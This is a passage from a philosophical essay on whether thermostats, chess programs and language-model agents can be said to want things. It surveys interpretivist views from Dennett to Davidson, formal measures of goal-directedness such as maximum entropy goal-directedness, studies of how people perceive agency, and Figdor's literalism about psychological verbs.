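With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs. An ordinary thermostat wired to a train's speedometer would regulate the train's speed without any change inside it. The improved one would have no shivering people to count or windows to check, so its internal states would change. Eventually the only job we can imagine for it is controlling the temperature of a room, and then we say that its beliefs are about heat and about this room. Dennett thinks there is "no magic moment" at which it begins to represent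 the world. People are further along the same path, with so many connections to their surroundings that only a near-perfect copy of the Earth could replace the real one without our noticing.

This supports the earlier observation that a thermostat with three sensors is harder to describe as controlling only the state of a sensor. It is weaker evidence that the improved device wants anything. Quinn's man, who turns on every radio he sees, might buy batteries, repair aerials and talk intelligently about radios without seeing anything good about having them on. Dennett would answer that if ascribing to the man a desire for radios to be on is the best way to predict all this, then the man has that desire, whether or not he sees any good in it. Readers who found that answer unsatisfying for a simple disposition will probably still find it unsatisfying for a complicated one.

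### McCarthy's machines and Searle's complaint

McCarthy, a computer scientist, reached a similar view, which he expected to need in his work. He thought ascribing a want to a machine is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict its behavior or repair it. An ascription can be legitimate without being useful. McCarthy thought such ascriptions are most straightforward for machines we understand completely, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose structure we hardly know.

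McCarthy also gave conditions for a good set of ascribed beliefs and goals. The beliefs should include the obvious consequences of other beliefs, be as consistent as possible, change sensibly as information comes in and not change too fast. The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two sets explain the same behaviour, we should prefer the one with fewer beliefs. McCarthy intended this last condition to prevent us from ascribing beliefs to a stone. It also rules out ascribing them to the lectern, since we can explain its behaviour without them.

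These conditions apply to the whole set at once. McCarthy compared the task to breaking a cipher. A codebreaker can't prove that her solution is the only one, but she will almost never find a second that makes sense unless the message is very short. A thermostat's behavior is like a very short message, so simple that several interpretations can fit it, which may be why people can argue for so long about what it believes.

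Searle found this approach absurd. In *Minds, Brains and Science* (1984), he recalled asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy gave the same three as in his paper. Searle admired the courage of the answer, but he had already objected to the idea in 1980. He wrote then that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, and that nothing on the wall of a room could have beliefs like that. He added that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies this must be false.

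Searle's list of adjectives is not a strong argument. McCarthy had already rejected objections of the form "unless it also does X", because he wanted to ascribe mental qualities one at a time. A dog's belief that its dinner is in the bowl may never be dogmatic or superstitious either. Searle's other point is harder to answer. McCarthy could say that his theory does distinguish people from thermostats, since it gives a thermostat three beliefs and a person a vast number, including beliefs about her own beliefs. But Searle thinks the difference is one of kind, because the thermostat's beliefs are only as-if beliefs. On that view, having three of them brings the thermostat no closer to having a real belief, so counting beliefs cannot settle the dispute.

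### A stricter interpreter

Donald Davidson held that desires are what the best interpretation ascribes, yet he denied them to nearly every machine. In essays published in 1975 and 1982, he argued that only a creature with a language can have beliefs. Since he thought that all other attitudes depend on beliefs, he concluded that only such a creature can want anything.

Davidson's argument relies on the idea of error. If you believe there is a coin in your pocket, and you empty the pocket and find none, you are surprised. He thought this surprise involves realising that your belief was false. He held that a creature can have beliefs only if it has some grasp of the difference between what it believes and what is so. He thought we get this grasp from talking to one another, because to interpret other speakers we have to decide when they are right about the world we share and when they are mistaken.

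Davidson also considered a heat-seeking missile. An observer who knew nothing about missiles might have no better way to explain its movements than to say that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane. Davidson thought this observer would be justified but wrong. The better explanation is that people who wanted to destroy aeroplanes built the missile to move like that, which does not imply that the missile can do the many other things a creature with desires could do.

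On Davidson's view, neither the thermostat nor the chess program wants anything. A language-model agent produces sentences, so if it wants nothing either, that would have to be for another reason, such as having no grasp of error. The view also implies that dogs don't want anything, which most people will take as a reason to reject it. A dog that scratches at an empty bowl and then goes to the cupboard has corrected something, and it's not obvious that it needs the concept of a mistake to do so. Davidson could reply that we describe the dog in terms of wants because we have no better vocabulary for it. The same might be true of the chess program. If he is right, we can usefully predict what the dog and the program will do by ascribing wants to them, even if neither wants anything.

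### Stich's chocolate and Stich's puppets

People don't always want what they ought to want. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, gives the example of Smith, who knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but buys a chocolate bar at the checkout and eats it. Brown dislikes hot weather and doesn't find spiders pretty, but he spends his holiday in the Nevada desert looking for one to add to his collection. If an agent's desires are those it ought to have, then Smith doesn't want the chocolate and Brown doesn't want the spider, although they plainly do.

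The same trouble arises with beliefs. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives the wrong change, we suppose that he is bad at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat us. Dennett can reply that we only start by assuming perfect rationality, and revise that assumption as we learn more about Smith. Stich thinks this is an improvement, but he would drop the ideal altogether. He thinks we work out what other people believe by imagining ourselves in their place, so we easily understand errors we might make but can't make sense of errors that are too strange.

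Stich is probably right about how we understand Smith, since most of us have eaten something we shouldn't have. But imagining ourselves in another's place is less helpful with machines. A chess program that gives up its queen for no visible reason may be following a plan that no human would think of, and if we imagined ourselves in its place, we would think it had blundered. Asking what move would be good works better here. If the program has a fault that no person has, neither method works, and the programmer will have to read the code.

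Stich's other objection is that a useful ascription may be false. He quotes a 1980 reply in which Dennett conceded that we would change our minds about some people if they turned out to be puppets Martians were operating by remote control. Stich asks why that should matter. We could go on predicting the puppets by treating them as having desires, so if predictive success is all there is to having desires, the puppets have them.

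A natural reply is to compare how well different interpretations predict behaviour. Suppose Nora's brother wears an earpiece, and a grandmaster tells him every move. He plays as though he had a brilliant plan, but he would stop playing that way if someone jammed the signal. An interpretation that includes the grandmaster predicts this, and one that ascribes the plan to the brother doesn't, so the better interpretation ascribes the plan to the grandmaster. The puppets are a similar case. But this reply requires us to look at what produces the behaviour before we can say whose desire it is, and the intentional stance was supposed to make that unnecessary.

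### Bennett's condition

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks interpretivists could avoid ascribing desires to thermostats by requiring that a desire be ascribed only where it brings together episodes that have nothing else in common. Dennett had already noticed this unifying role, but Bennett proposes making it a requirement.

He describes an animal that waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it picks up a trace of a certain chemical in the water. This gets it food, but we don't need the idea of food to describe what it does, because the same stimulus always produces the same movement. Another animal gets food in many ways, prompted by different sights and smells. These occasions have no single stimulus or movement in common. But each time, there was something the animal could do to get food, or at least its surroundings seemed that way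 to it, and it did that thing. So we have a reason to mention food, and to say that the animal wants it.

By this test, much natural-sounding talk is unjustified. In *Dennett's Ark*, Johnson-Laird describes how a paramecium, a single-celled creature, backs away from an obstacle and swims off in another direction, and how natural it is to suppose that it has decided to change course. If bumping into something always produces this movement, Bennett's condition gives us no reason to think it has decided anything. The ordinary thermostat also fails, because only a cold sensor ever makes it turn on the heater. The improved thermostat passes, because it buys fuel on one day and reports a draughty window on another, and what these actions have in common is that they help to keep the room warm.

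The condition also helps us decide what a thing wants. If a monkey gives a cry and its companions climb trees, it may want them to climb, or it may want them to believe that a leopard is nearby. The second answer is better supported if the monkey also gives the cry when climbing would not be the sensible response to a leopard.

A chess program seems to pass, because no feature of the board and no type of move is common to all the occasions on which it protects its rook. A critic could object that the program's code explains all of these moves, so a single mechanism does unite them. But another program may protect its rook just as well with completely different code, and what the two programs share is easiest to state as an aim. Whether this is enough depends on whether we are trying to explain one machine or everything that plays chess well. Bennett accepts that this kind of justification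 is a matter of degree.

### A machine that looks everything up

How a machine produces its moves might still matter. Stich reports Dennett's example of Sally, a robot that acts exactly as a woman called Mary would, although its program works quite differently from Mary's mind. Dennett accepts that we could predict Sally's actions just as well by ascribing all of Mary's beliefs and desires to it.

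In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, in which programmers write out every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour and store them all in a machine. Whatever a person types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would talk as sensibly as anyone, but Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster.

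A lookup table for chess would store a good reply to every possible course of play. It would never calculate anything, but Nora could predict it as she predicts any other program, by supposing that it wants to win. It would even satisfy Bennett's condition, since its entries are separate and have the aim of winning in common. So if the lookup table wants nothing, successful interpretation is not sufficient for wanting.

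The usual reply is that nobody could build such a table. If Nora has 30 possible moves each time and makes 40 moves in a game, the table needs about 10⁵⁹ entries, about a billion times the number of atoms in the Earth. Dennett similarly argues that brains can't store every answer, because they have to produce an almost unlimited variety of sensible behaviour from a limited number of cells. On this reply, a machine that succeeds over a wide enough range of situations must have compact general methods inside it, at least in any world like ours.

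On this reply, predictive success is good evidence of the right sort of inner workings. But Block was asking whether wanting is nothing more than predictive success, and a machine can be a counterexample even if there isn't enough matter to build it. An interpretivist can insist that the table does want to win, or can say that the aim belongs to whoever worked out its entries, as the brother's plan belongs to the grandmaster. Many chess programs contain a small version of the table, a stored list from which they play their opening moves. Nora can't tell when the list has run out and the search has begun, and she goes on predicting the program in the same way.

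## Formal measures of goal-directedness

We can predict both a thermostat and a chess program by asking what each wants, but the question helps much more with the chess program. Several computer scientists have tried to measure this kind of difference. They describe a system's behaviour by its policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its goal by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. It seems natural to call a system goal-directed if its policy maximises some utility function.

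Maximising a utility function isn't enough to make a system goal-directed, because every policy maximises some utility function. A timer that heats a room for 20 minutes in every hour perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to following that schedule and 0 to anything else. A rock on a ledge maximises a function that assigns 1 to lying still there.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) proved a general version of this. They assign a system a goal and a belief about its surroundings, which may be false, and ask whether its actions would give it the best possible chance of success if the belief were true. Every system is optimal under at least one description of this kind, because it can be given a goal and belief on which nothing it does affects its chance of success. If its behaviour isn't random, there is also a description under which that behaviour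 is the *only* optimal one. For example, we can suppose the timer believes that heating the room at the wrong minute even once would make success impossible from then on. Random behaviour can't be uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of fixed behaviours that would each do just as well.

So nobody can identify agents by checking whether their behaviour is optimal for some goal. McGregor and colleagues suspect that explaining a real agent by a belief like the timer's would rarely if ever be fruitful, but their framework cannot rank one description above another. It lacks Dennett's requirement that an interpretation should tell us something we didn't already know, which he used to dismiss the lectern's desire to stay where it is.

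One way to add this requirement is to penalize complicated goals. To state the timer's goal, we have to write out its schedule, so the goal is no shorter than the behaviour it should explain. The goal "win at chess", by contrast, is far shorter than a list of the moves it explains.

### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two hypotheses about a system. If it is a device, some rule connects its inputs directly to its outputs. If it is an agent, it has a goal and usually does whatever best serves that goal. They began with even odds and used Bayes' rule to update them:

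P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the possible goals, and D is its probability averaged over the possible rules. Both averages can give more weight to some goals or rules than to others.

They tested this by moving a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypothesis, the triangle followed a fixed rule that based each move only on its last move and what was in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion rules. Under the agent hypothesis, it was trying to reach one of the four balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent hypothesis was about 940 times as probable as the device hypothesis. The agent hypothesis was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was so hard to reach that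 getting there outweighed the detours as evidence. When the triangle ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, the device hypothesis was much more probable. Neither hypothesis explained a hundred random moves well, but the device hypothesis had a probability of 0.92.

In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon but turned towards the green one before arriving. The hypothesis that the triangle was a device explained this better than the hypothesis that it was an agent with a fixed goal, but the hypothesis that it was an agent that occasionally changed goals explained it better still. Whether the triangle was classed as a device or an agent therefore depended on which kinds of agent Orseau and colleagues had allowed for.

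The result also depends on which goals are on the list. They didn't include running in circles, but we can use their formula to calculate the effect of adding it as a fifth goal. Under the device hypothesis, the triangle's 25 circling moves had a probability of about 1 in 66 million. Under the agent hypothesis with the fifth goal, the same moves would have a probability of at least 1 in 130, which would favor the agent hypothesis by about half a million to one.

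Orseau and colleagues suggest discouraging contrived goals by giving a description that is ℓ bits long a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), so that ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less probable. This works well against the timer's goal, but the goal of running in circles is as short as the rule for doing so, so the weighting would leave the two hypotheses about equal. They think the same is true of a thermostat, since "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as long as "keep the temperature close to the setting". The device description is better for a falling stone, because anyone who says the stone wants to reach the ground must still explain why its path is a parabola. The agent description is better for the network that suggests moves in AlphaGo, which plays well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a long list of apparently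 arbitrary numbers, whereas its goal is just to win at Go.

Penalizing hypotheses only for their length creates a further problem. A short program can take any goal, work out which action would serve it best and output that action. This program is itself a rule connecting inputs to outputs, so any agent can be redescribed as a device by adding a small fixed length, and the device hypothesis never scores much worse than the agent hypothesis. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider penalizing devices for computing time as well. But if agents' planning time still carries no penalty, everything may look like an agent, so they suggest compensating by, for example, doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. No fact about a thermostat or a chess program determines whether that penalty should be doubled or tripled.

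### The mouse and the cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares a goal with pure chance instead of with a device. It avoids the triviality problem by choosing in advance which features of the world the goal can be about. For a mouse, one such feature might be whether it gets cheese. If these features don't include the mouse's own moves, nobody can credit it with the goal of making exactly the moves it makes.

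In their main example, a mouse in the middle of a grid sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and then moves left or right. The utility function assigns 1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it.

To measure how goal-directed the mouse is, we first need to know what to expect from a mouse that is after the cheese but may not be very good at getting it. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, since any less random policy would build in extra assumptions about how the mouse behaves. Randomness here means entropy, which gives the measure its name, maximum entropy goal-directedness. From these policies, they choose the one that best predicts what the mouse really does, and subtract the score that pure guessing would get:

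MEG = max over π* of E[ Σ ( ln π*(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here π* is one of these most random policies, and π*(d | s) is the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move d in situation s. The mouse has n available moves, so guessing at random gives each a probability of 1/n. The sum covers all the mouse's decisions, and E is the average over what happens when the mouse follows its real policy.

With only one decision, the most random policies have a simple form. They go towards the cheese with probability

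e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. If β is 0, the mouse moves at random, and as β increases, the probability approaches 1. If β is below 0, the mouse tends to avoid the cheese.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The best prediction also uses 0.8, which requires β = ln 2. Its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. A 50/50 guess gives ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, with a log-probability of 0, and scores 0.69.

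Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving β compensates for it. The score lies between 0 and the sum of ln n over all the decisions. It is 0 if nothing the system does affects the outcomes that the utility function covers. If the observer doesn't know what the goal is, she can try a class of utility functions and take the highest score. If the goal can only be about whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three functions to try: one that favours getting it, one that favours missing it and one that is indifferent.

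### What a thermostat scores

We can apply MacDermott and colleagues' formula to the thermostat described earlier, although they don't discuss thermostats. Each time the sensor reads 19.5 or 20.5 degrees, the thermostat decides whether the heater should be on or off. The utility function assigns 1 if the room temperature then moves back towards 20 degrees and 0 otherwise. The timer makes its two decisions an hour at fixed times, whatever the temperature. In the table, the scores for the mice come from the paper, and the others are new calculations.

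| System | What it does | Score per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | Goes to the cheese four times in five | 0.19 |
| Mouse | Always goes to the cheese | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| Thermostat | Always moves the room towards 20 °C | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| Thermostat wired backwards | Always moves the room away from 20 °C | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| Timer, window shut | Always moves the room towards 20 °C | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| Timer, window open | Moves the room towards 20 °C half the time | 0 |
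| Rock | The only thing it can do | ln 1 = 0 |

The thermostat gets the highest possible score for a choice between two actions. So does a thermostat that always does the worst thing, because an observer who expects this will never be wrong. MacDermott and colleagues note this and say the score could be made negative for systems that do worse than chance. They leave it positive for simplicity, and think this fits the idea that the score measures how unlikely the system's results are to be accidental. A mouse that always avoids the cheese is responding to it, but the score doesn't distinguish a mouse that does this because it hates cheese from a thermostat that does the worst thing because it was wired backwards.

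The score is best understood as a measure of the evidence that the system isn't acting at random. This evidence accumulates with each decision, so the score is a poor guide to how much a system wants something. Suppose a chess program has 30 legal moves in each position, exactly one of which is best, and always plays that one. It scores ln 30, or about 3.4, for each move, and 136 for a game of 40 moves. The thermostat would exceed that total with its 197th decision, after about four days.

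The measure also compares goal-based predictions with pure chance, which is easy to beat. An engineer who knows when the thermostat switches on and off can predict it perfectly without mentioning a goal, which is why the comparison between agents and devices came out roughly even. A perfect score on this measure shows that assuming a goal gives better predictions than guessing, but not that it gives better predictions than knowing the rule.

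The timer's score depends heavily on the test conditions. While the window stays shut, the timer turns the heater on and off at exactly the right moments and looks as goal-directed as the thermostat. With the window open, the room is always too cold, so turning the heater off is always a mistake, and the timer's score falls to 0 while the thermostat's stays at 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure applies only to the range of circumstances in which it has been used. They suggest that changing the circumstances might help to separate true goals from goals that merely happen to fit the behaviour.

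### Actions with different effects

MacDermott and colleagues describe a test by Zachary Kenton and colleagues in which a system counts as an agent if it would act differently when its environment changed so that its actions had different effects. The thermostat fails because it would keep switching on an air conditioner in a cold room if somebody connected it to one by mistake, as in Perry's example. The program in the two-room game passes while it is learning but fails once its learning is turned off.

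This test comes closer than a predictability score to what people mean by doing something *in order to* get a result. But whether a system passes depends on what we count as part of it. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, note that Kenton's definition takes into account how the system came about. An engineer who knew that the switch would operate an air conditioner would have wired the thermostat differently, so the thermostat and its engineer together might pass. MacDermott and colleagues also object that the test requires someone to label certain variables as mechanisms but doesn't define a mechanism. When they drew two diagrams of essentially the same mouse, the test identified an agent only in the one with these labels.

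### Reading beliefs into a machine

Another approach is to check whether a system's internal states could be beliefs. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, match each internal state of a machine with a belief about something hidden from the machine. The matching is consistent if the belief changes as Bayes' rule requires whenever an input changes the machine's state.

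One of their examples is a machine that sees coin tosses but stores only the number of heads minus the number of tails. We can interpret it as working out which of two coins somebody is tossing. Suppose one coin lands heads two times in three and the other one time in three, and the machine begins with even odds. Each head doubles the odds on the first coin, and each tail halves them. A difference of 2 always means odds of 4 to 1 on the first coin, whether the machine has seen two heads or five heads and three tails.

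But if one coin lands heads three-quarters of the time and the other a quarter of the time, each head triples the odds, and a difference of 2 means odds of 9 to 1. This interpretation is just as consistent, and nothing in the machine gives us a reason to prefer either one. Every machine also has a trivial interpretation, in which it has nothing to be uncertain about. The beliefs in a consistent interpretation can also be false, since the machine would work the same way if nobody were tossing a coin.

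Biehl and Virgo extended the test to goals. They look for beliefs and rewards that would make each of the machine's actions the best one, given what it believes at that moment. The rewards are part of the interpretation, and the machine never receives them. This test is stricter than one that looks only at behaviour, because the machine's inner states must also change in a way that fits the beliefs. It still doesn't exclude the chess lookup table. The table's state is its place in the game, and we can match each place with what a rational player would believe after the same moves. If the table stores the best replies, its actions will fit those beliefs too.

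A thermostat passes the belief part of the test almost automatically. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved that whenever a system can keep things within a chosen range, an observer can interpret it as having and updating beliefs about its surroundings. One of their examples is a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees. But the observer chooses the range, the beliefs may be trivial, and in their view the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system. They add that the interpretation isn't arbitrary, because the patterns that make it possible are real. McCarthy could cite this theorem to defend the three beliefs he ascribed to his thermostat, but it would not persuade Searle that they were more than as-if beliefs.

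### Is there an objective measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They begin with three variations on the mouse example. In the first, the grid contains no cheese, so all routes are equally good ways of getting it, and nobody can distinguish a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering about. In the second, a stone that craves cheese but can't move replaces the mouse. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

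These cases would refute a definition that counts a system as goal-directed whenever its behaviour is optimal, but not maximum entropy goal-directedness, which is 0 in all three because nothing the mouse or the stone does affects the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard recognise that the score is 0 when the cheese is missing, but reply that 0 is also the highest score available there, so every way of behaving is equally goal-directed. This is true, but if the score measures evidence, it means only that an empty grid is a bad place to look for evidence, and we can test the mouse in a grid with cheese instead.

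We can't do the same for the explorer who is looking for the fountain of youth. Nothing he does affects whether he drinks from it, so he scores 0 for that goal however hard he searches. This is a defect if the score is supposed to track what he wants, because a measure that uses only the real world misses desires for things that don't exist. The framework of McGregor and colleagues avoids this by judging a system's actions against the surroundings it believes it is in, and the explorer's search makes sense in a world that contains the fountain. But the freedom to choose those surroundings also let them find a goal for the timer, and a measure that allows any imagined world finds goals everywhere.

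Strawson's Weather Watchers are a problem for every measure of behaviour. They long for sun but can't act, so they would score 0, the same as a stone.

Another of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples has two mice in the same grid. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to judge whether this is a bluff or a poor sense of smell. When each mouse's best move depends on the other's, the causal diagrams that MacDermott and colleagues use no longer work, because they can't contain loops. Methods from game theory can handle some of these cases, but the calculations soon become too long. These limitations of particular methods don't show that there is no fact about what either mouse is trying to do.

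Their most general objection, which applies to any definition of a goal, is that the same behaviour can fit several goals, some more specific than others. The mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it may want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it for later. Further experiments can separate some of these goals, for example by swapping the cheese for another kind, but there is always a more specific description to consider. Even the thermostat's behaviour fits more than one goal. Some differences between descriptions would never show up in behaviour. As McGregor and colleagues point out, a person can believe that there are seven biscuits in a jar without believing that the square of their number is 49.

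Maximum entropy goal-directedness tends to favour narrow goals. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues used a simulated agent that had to cross a windy grid without falling off a cliff. When it could finish on any of four squares, the best policy scored 18.9 for that goal. When the researchers searched for the goal that fitted best, the same policy scored 35.4, because it always headed for the nearer squares and so looked as though it wanted only those. Fewer policies do well at reaching the nearer squares, so success is stronger evidence against chance. Narrowing the goal further eventually leads to the goal of doing exactly what the agent does, which is the trivial goal that the measure was supposed to exclude. The choice of variables prevents this only if it is sensible.

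According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), experiments could in principle identify a system's goal if, among other things, the system maximised its utility perfectly and the observer could design new environments for it, but language-model agents are unlikely to meet all the conditions.

Looking inside the system may not settle the matter either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that systems don't store their goals in any recognisable form. This is weak evidence, because another method might have worked, as they partly admit. It is also doubtful that these networks had goals. Butlin denied that an image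 classifier is trying to achieve anything, and would presumably say the same of these networks.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a model fits a system rather than a property of the system itself. They are right that the score depends on the choice of variables and environment, but that does not make it a matter of opinion. A train's speed also depends on what it is measured against, but its speed relative to the track is still a matter of fact. Likewise, anyone who applies the formula with the same variables to the mouse that finds the cheese four times in five will get 0.19. The probability that Orseau and colleagues calculate is subjective in a stronger sense, as they say, because two people who watch the same triangle can start with different estimates of how likely it is to be an agent.

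## Literal, metaphorical and fictional talk of machines wanting

People say things like "the thermostat wants the room warmer" as soon as something moves or responds in a certain way. Psychologists have studied what prompts these remarks, but what people mean by them is a separate question. Speakers may be stating something they believe, drawing a comparison or playing along with a pretence.

### How readily people see wants

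For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film about two and a half minutes long in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They animated the shapes by moving pieces of cardboard slightly between exposures. They showed the film twice to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, usually people but birds in two cases. A typical story had two men fighting over a woman. The remaining woman described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, but she eventually called the large triangle "he".

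Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36 women, to treat the movements as the actions of people. This group's answers show how far people agree about what the shapes want, but not how often people see wants unprompted. Thirty-three of the 36 said the disc went into the rectangle to get away from the fight or hide from the large triangle. A third group, of 44, saw the film backwards. All but two again described human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner and the disc had come to kill him. Both groups saw the same shapes, so the shapes' appearance can't explain why the third group's stories varied more.

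Infants seem to see goals in moving shapes before they can talk. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues showed infants a small circle that repeatedly jumped over a rectangle to reach a large circle. They then removed the rectangle, and the small circle either went straight to the large one or jumped as before. The infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had already seen it many times. Infants who had first seen the same jumps with the rectangle out of the way looked equally long at both movements. The natural explanation is that the first group saw the jump as a way past an obstacle and expected the circle to go straight once the obstacle was gone. According to Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016), similar experiments have found the same pattern in infants as young as six months.

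The infants may not have thought that the circle *wanted* anything. In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, Csibra and Gergely (1998) compare two answers to why the chicken crossed the road: "To get to the other side" and "It wanted to be on the other side". The first refers only to an action, an outcome and whatever stands in the way. The second adds a state of the chicken's mind. They think infants begin with explanations of the first kind, but admit that their experiments can't rule out the second.

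On their account, children need to mention minds when an action makes no sense given how things really are. If the chicken crosses to reach grain that somebody has already swept up, we have to say it thinks the grain is still there. This may be why the candle beside the thermostat tempts people to say that something has fooled it. "It turns on the heater to warm the room" is enough to explain what the thermostat does until the candle keeps the heater off in a cold room.

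Adults also distinguish between kinds of mind. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, analysed 2,399 surveys completed online. In each, a respondent compared pairs of characters from a set of 13, usually on a single mental capacity such as feeling pain. The characters included a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. The ratings of 18 capacities fell into two groups. The first, which Gray and colleagues called experience, included hunger, pain, pleasure, consciousness and desire, and accounted for 88 per cent of the variation. The second, called agency, included planning, memory, self-control and thought, and accounted for 8 per cent. Respondents gave God much agency but little experience.

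People's judgments of desire correlated more closely with their judgments of feeling than with those of planning. Someone who thinks a chess program plans but feels nothing may therefore be reluctant to say that it literally wants to win. But the respondents only said which of two characters had *more* of a capacity, so we can't tell from their answers whether they thought Kismet had any desires at all.

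Later work on robots suggests that the observer's background also matters. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Nicolas Spatola and colleagues showed people examples of humans interacting with robots. East Asian participants who believed more strongly in spirits in nature were more inclined to attribute thought, but not emotion, to the robots. Western participants who held such beliefs more strongly were more inclined to attribute emotion, but not thought.

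### What seeing a want is evidence of

These studies show what prompts people to talk of wants. Heider and Simmel said they were not testing whether viewers' answers were correct. The large triangle in their film didn't want to catch the disc, because it was a piece of cardboard that moved only when somebody moved it. If two children had steered the triangles along the same paths by remote control, each trying to win the fight, real desires would have caused the movements, but viewers would have written the same stories.

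Freire and colleagues report the psychologist Justin Barrett's explanation of why people see too many agents. He argues that mistaking a bush in the wind for a predator is much less harmful than mistaking a predator for a bush, so evolution would favour a mechanism that gives many false alarms. If he is right, the impression that a machine wants something is weak evidence that it does.

Our readiness to see wants in machines is not evidence that machines lack them. People see wants in one another just as quickly, and they are usually right. If someone says her thermostat wants something, pointing out that she is anthropomorphising it (attributing human qualities to it) explains why she might say so even if it were false. To show that it is false, we need an account of what wanting requires.

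### Reading the verbs literally

Biologists write in scientific journals that neurons prefer some inputs to others and that plants decide. Figdor (2014), in *On the proper domain of psychological predicates*, argues that we should read these claims literally unless we have a reason not to. She holds that the verbs refer to the same capacities in neurons and plants as in people, a view she calls literalism in later work.

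Figdor's main argument is about verbs in general. A planet and a ballet dancer both literally rotate, although they have almost nothing else in common. Only the dancer literally pirouettes, because "pirouette" means a way of turning that belongs to ballet. Figdor thinks that many psychological verbs are like "rotate" and so aren't restricted to people. She allows that "covet" may apply only to people but sees no similar restriction on "want".

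Linguists can check whether a word changes meaning between two uses by having it cover both in one sentence. "The child and the computer had cookies stored away" sounds like a pun. "Babies and some neurons prefer certain patterns" does not, and Figdor takes this as evidence that "prefer" means the same thing for babies and neurons.

We can test whether "want" has unrelated meanings by using it once for two subjects. "Nora and the soup want salt" sounds like a pun, because the soup only lacks salt. "Nora and the thermostat want the room at 20 degrees" is odd, but it doesn't sound like a pun. This is some evidence that the thermostat's "want" is not a separate word that happens to sound the same. But it doesn't show that the sentence is true, or even that the speaker believes it. Sherlock Holmes is fictional and never lived anywhere, yet "Nora's uncle and Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street"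 doesn't sound like a pun either.

In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, Figdor explains that her view concerns what sentences mean, so a literal claim can still be false, and humans might turn out to be the only things with psychological capacities. A literalist could therefore say that "the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees" is literal and false. Figdor limits her discussion to biology, but mentions that advances in artificial intelligence might remove that limit.

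Figdor also argues that science can change what counts as an instance of something. In *1. The Problem*, she compares the present state of psychology with the period when chemists were working out the periodic table, which gave them a better way to identify gold than by its appearance. Similarly, psychologists have a mathematical model of how people decide, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, and the model also fits the behaviour of fruit flies. If deciding is the process that a model of this kind describes, then fruit flies make decisions too.

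If a mathematical description fits two things, they have something in common, but it may not be what the verb refers to. The same equations of negative feedback can describe a thermostat and the regulation of water in Nora's blood, but, as we saw, she doesn't want her blood to be 90 per cent water. So the equations can't be a model of *wanting*, though they may be a good model of something that wanting often involves.

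Critics have also offered alternatives to Figdor's view. *What do plants and bacteria want?* (2020) argues that most such uses extend senses the verbs already had, which may refer only to behaviour. A review of Figdor's book, *Pieces of Mind*, suggests that a plant's capacity could be similar to the human one without being the same capacity or an inferior version of it. Either account could be true of machines. A chess program might have something that deserves to be called a preference but differs from Nora's preference for tea in ways we don't yet have words for.

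### Likeness and pretence

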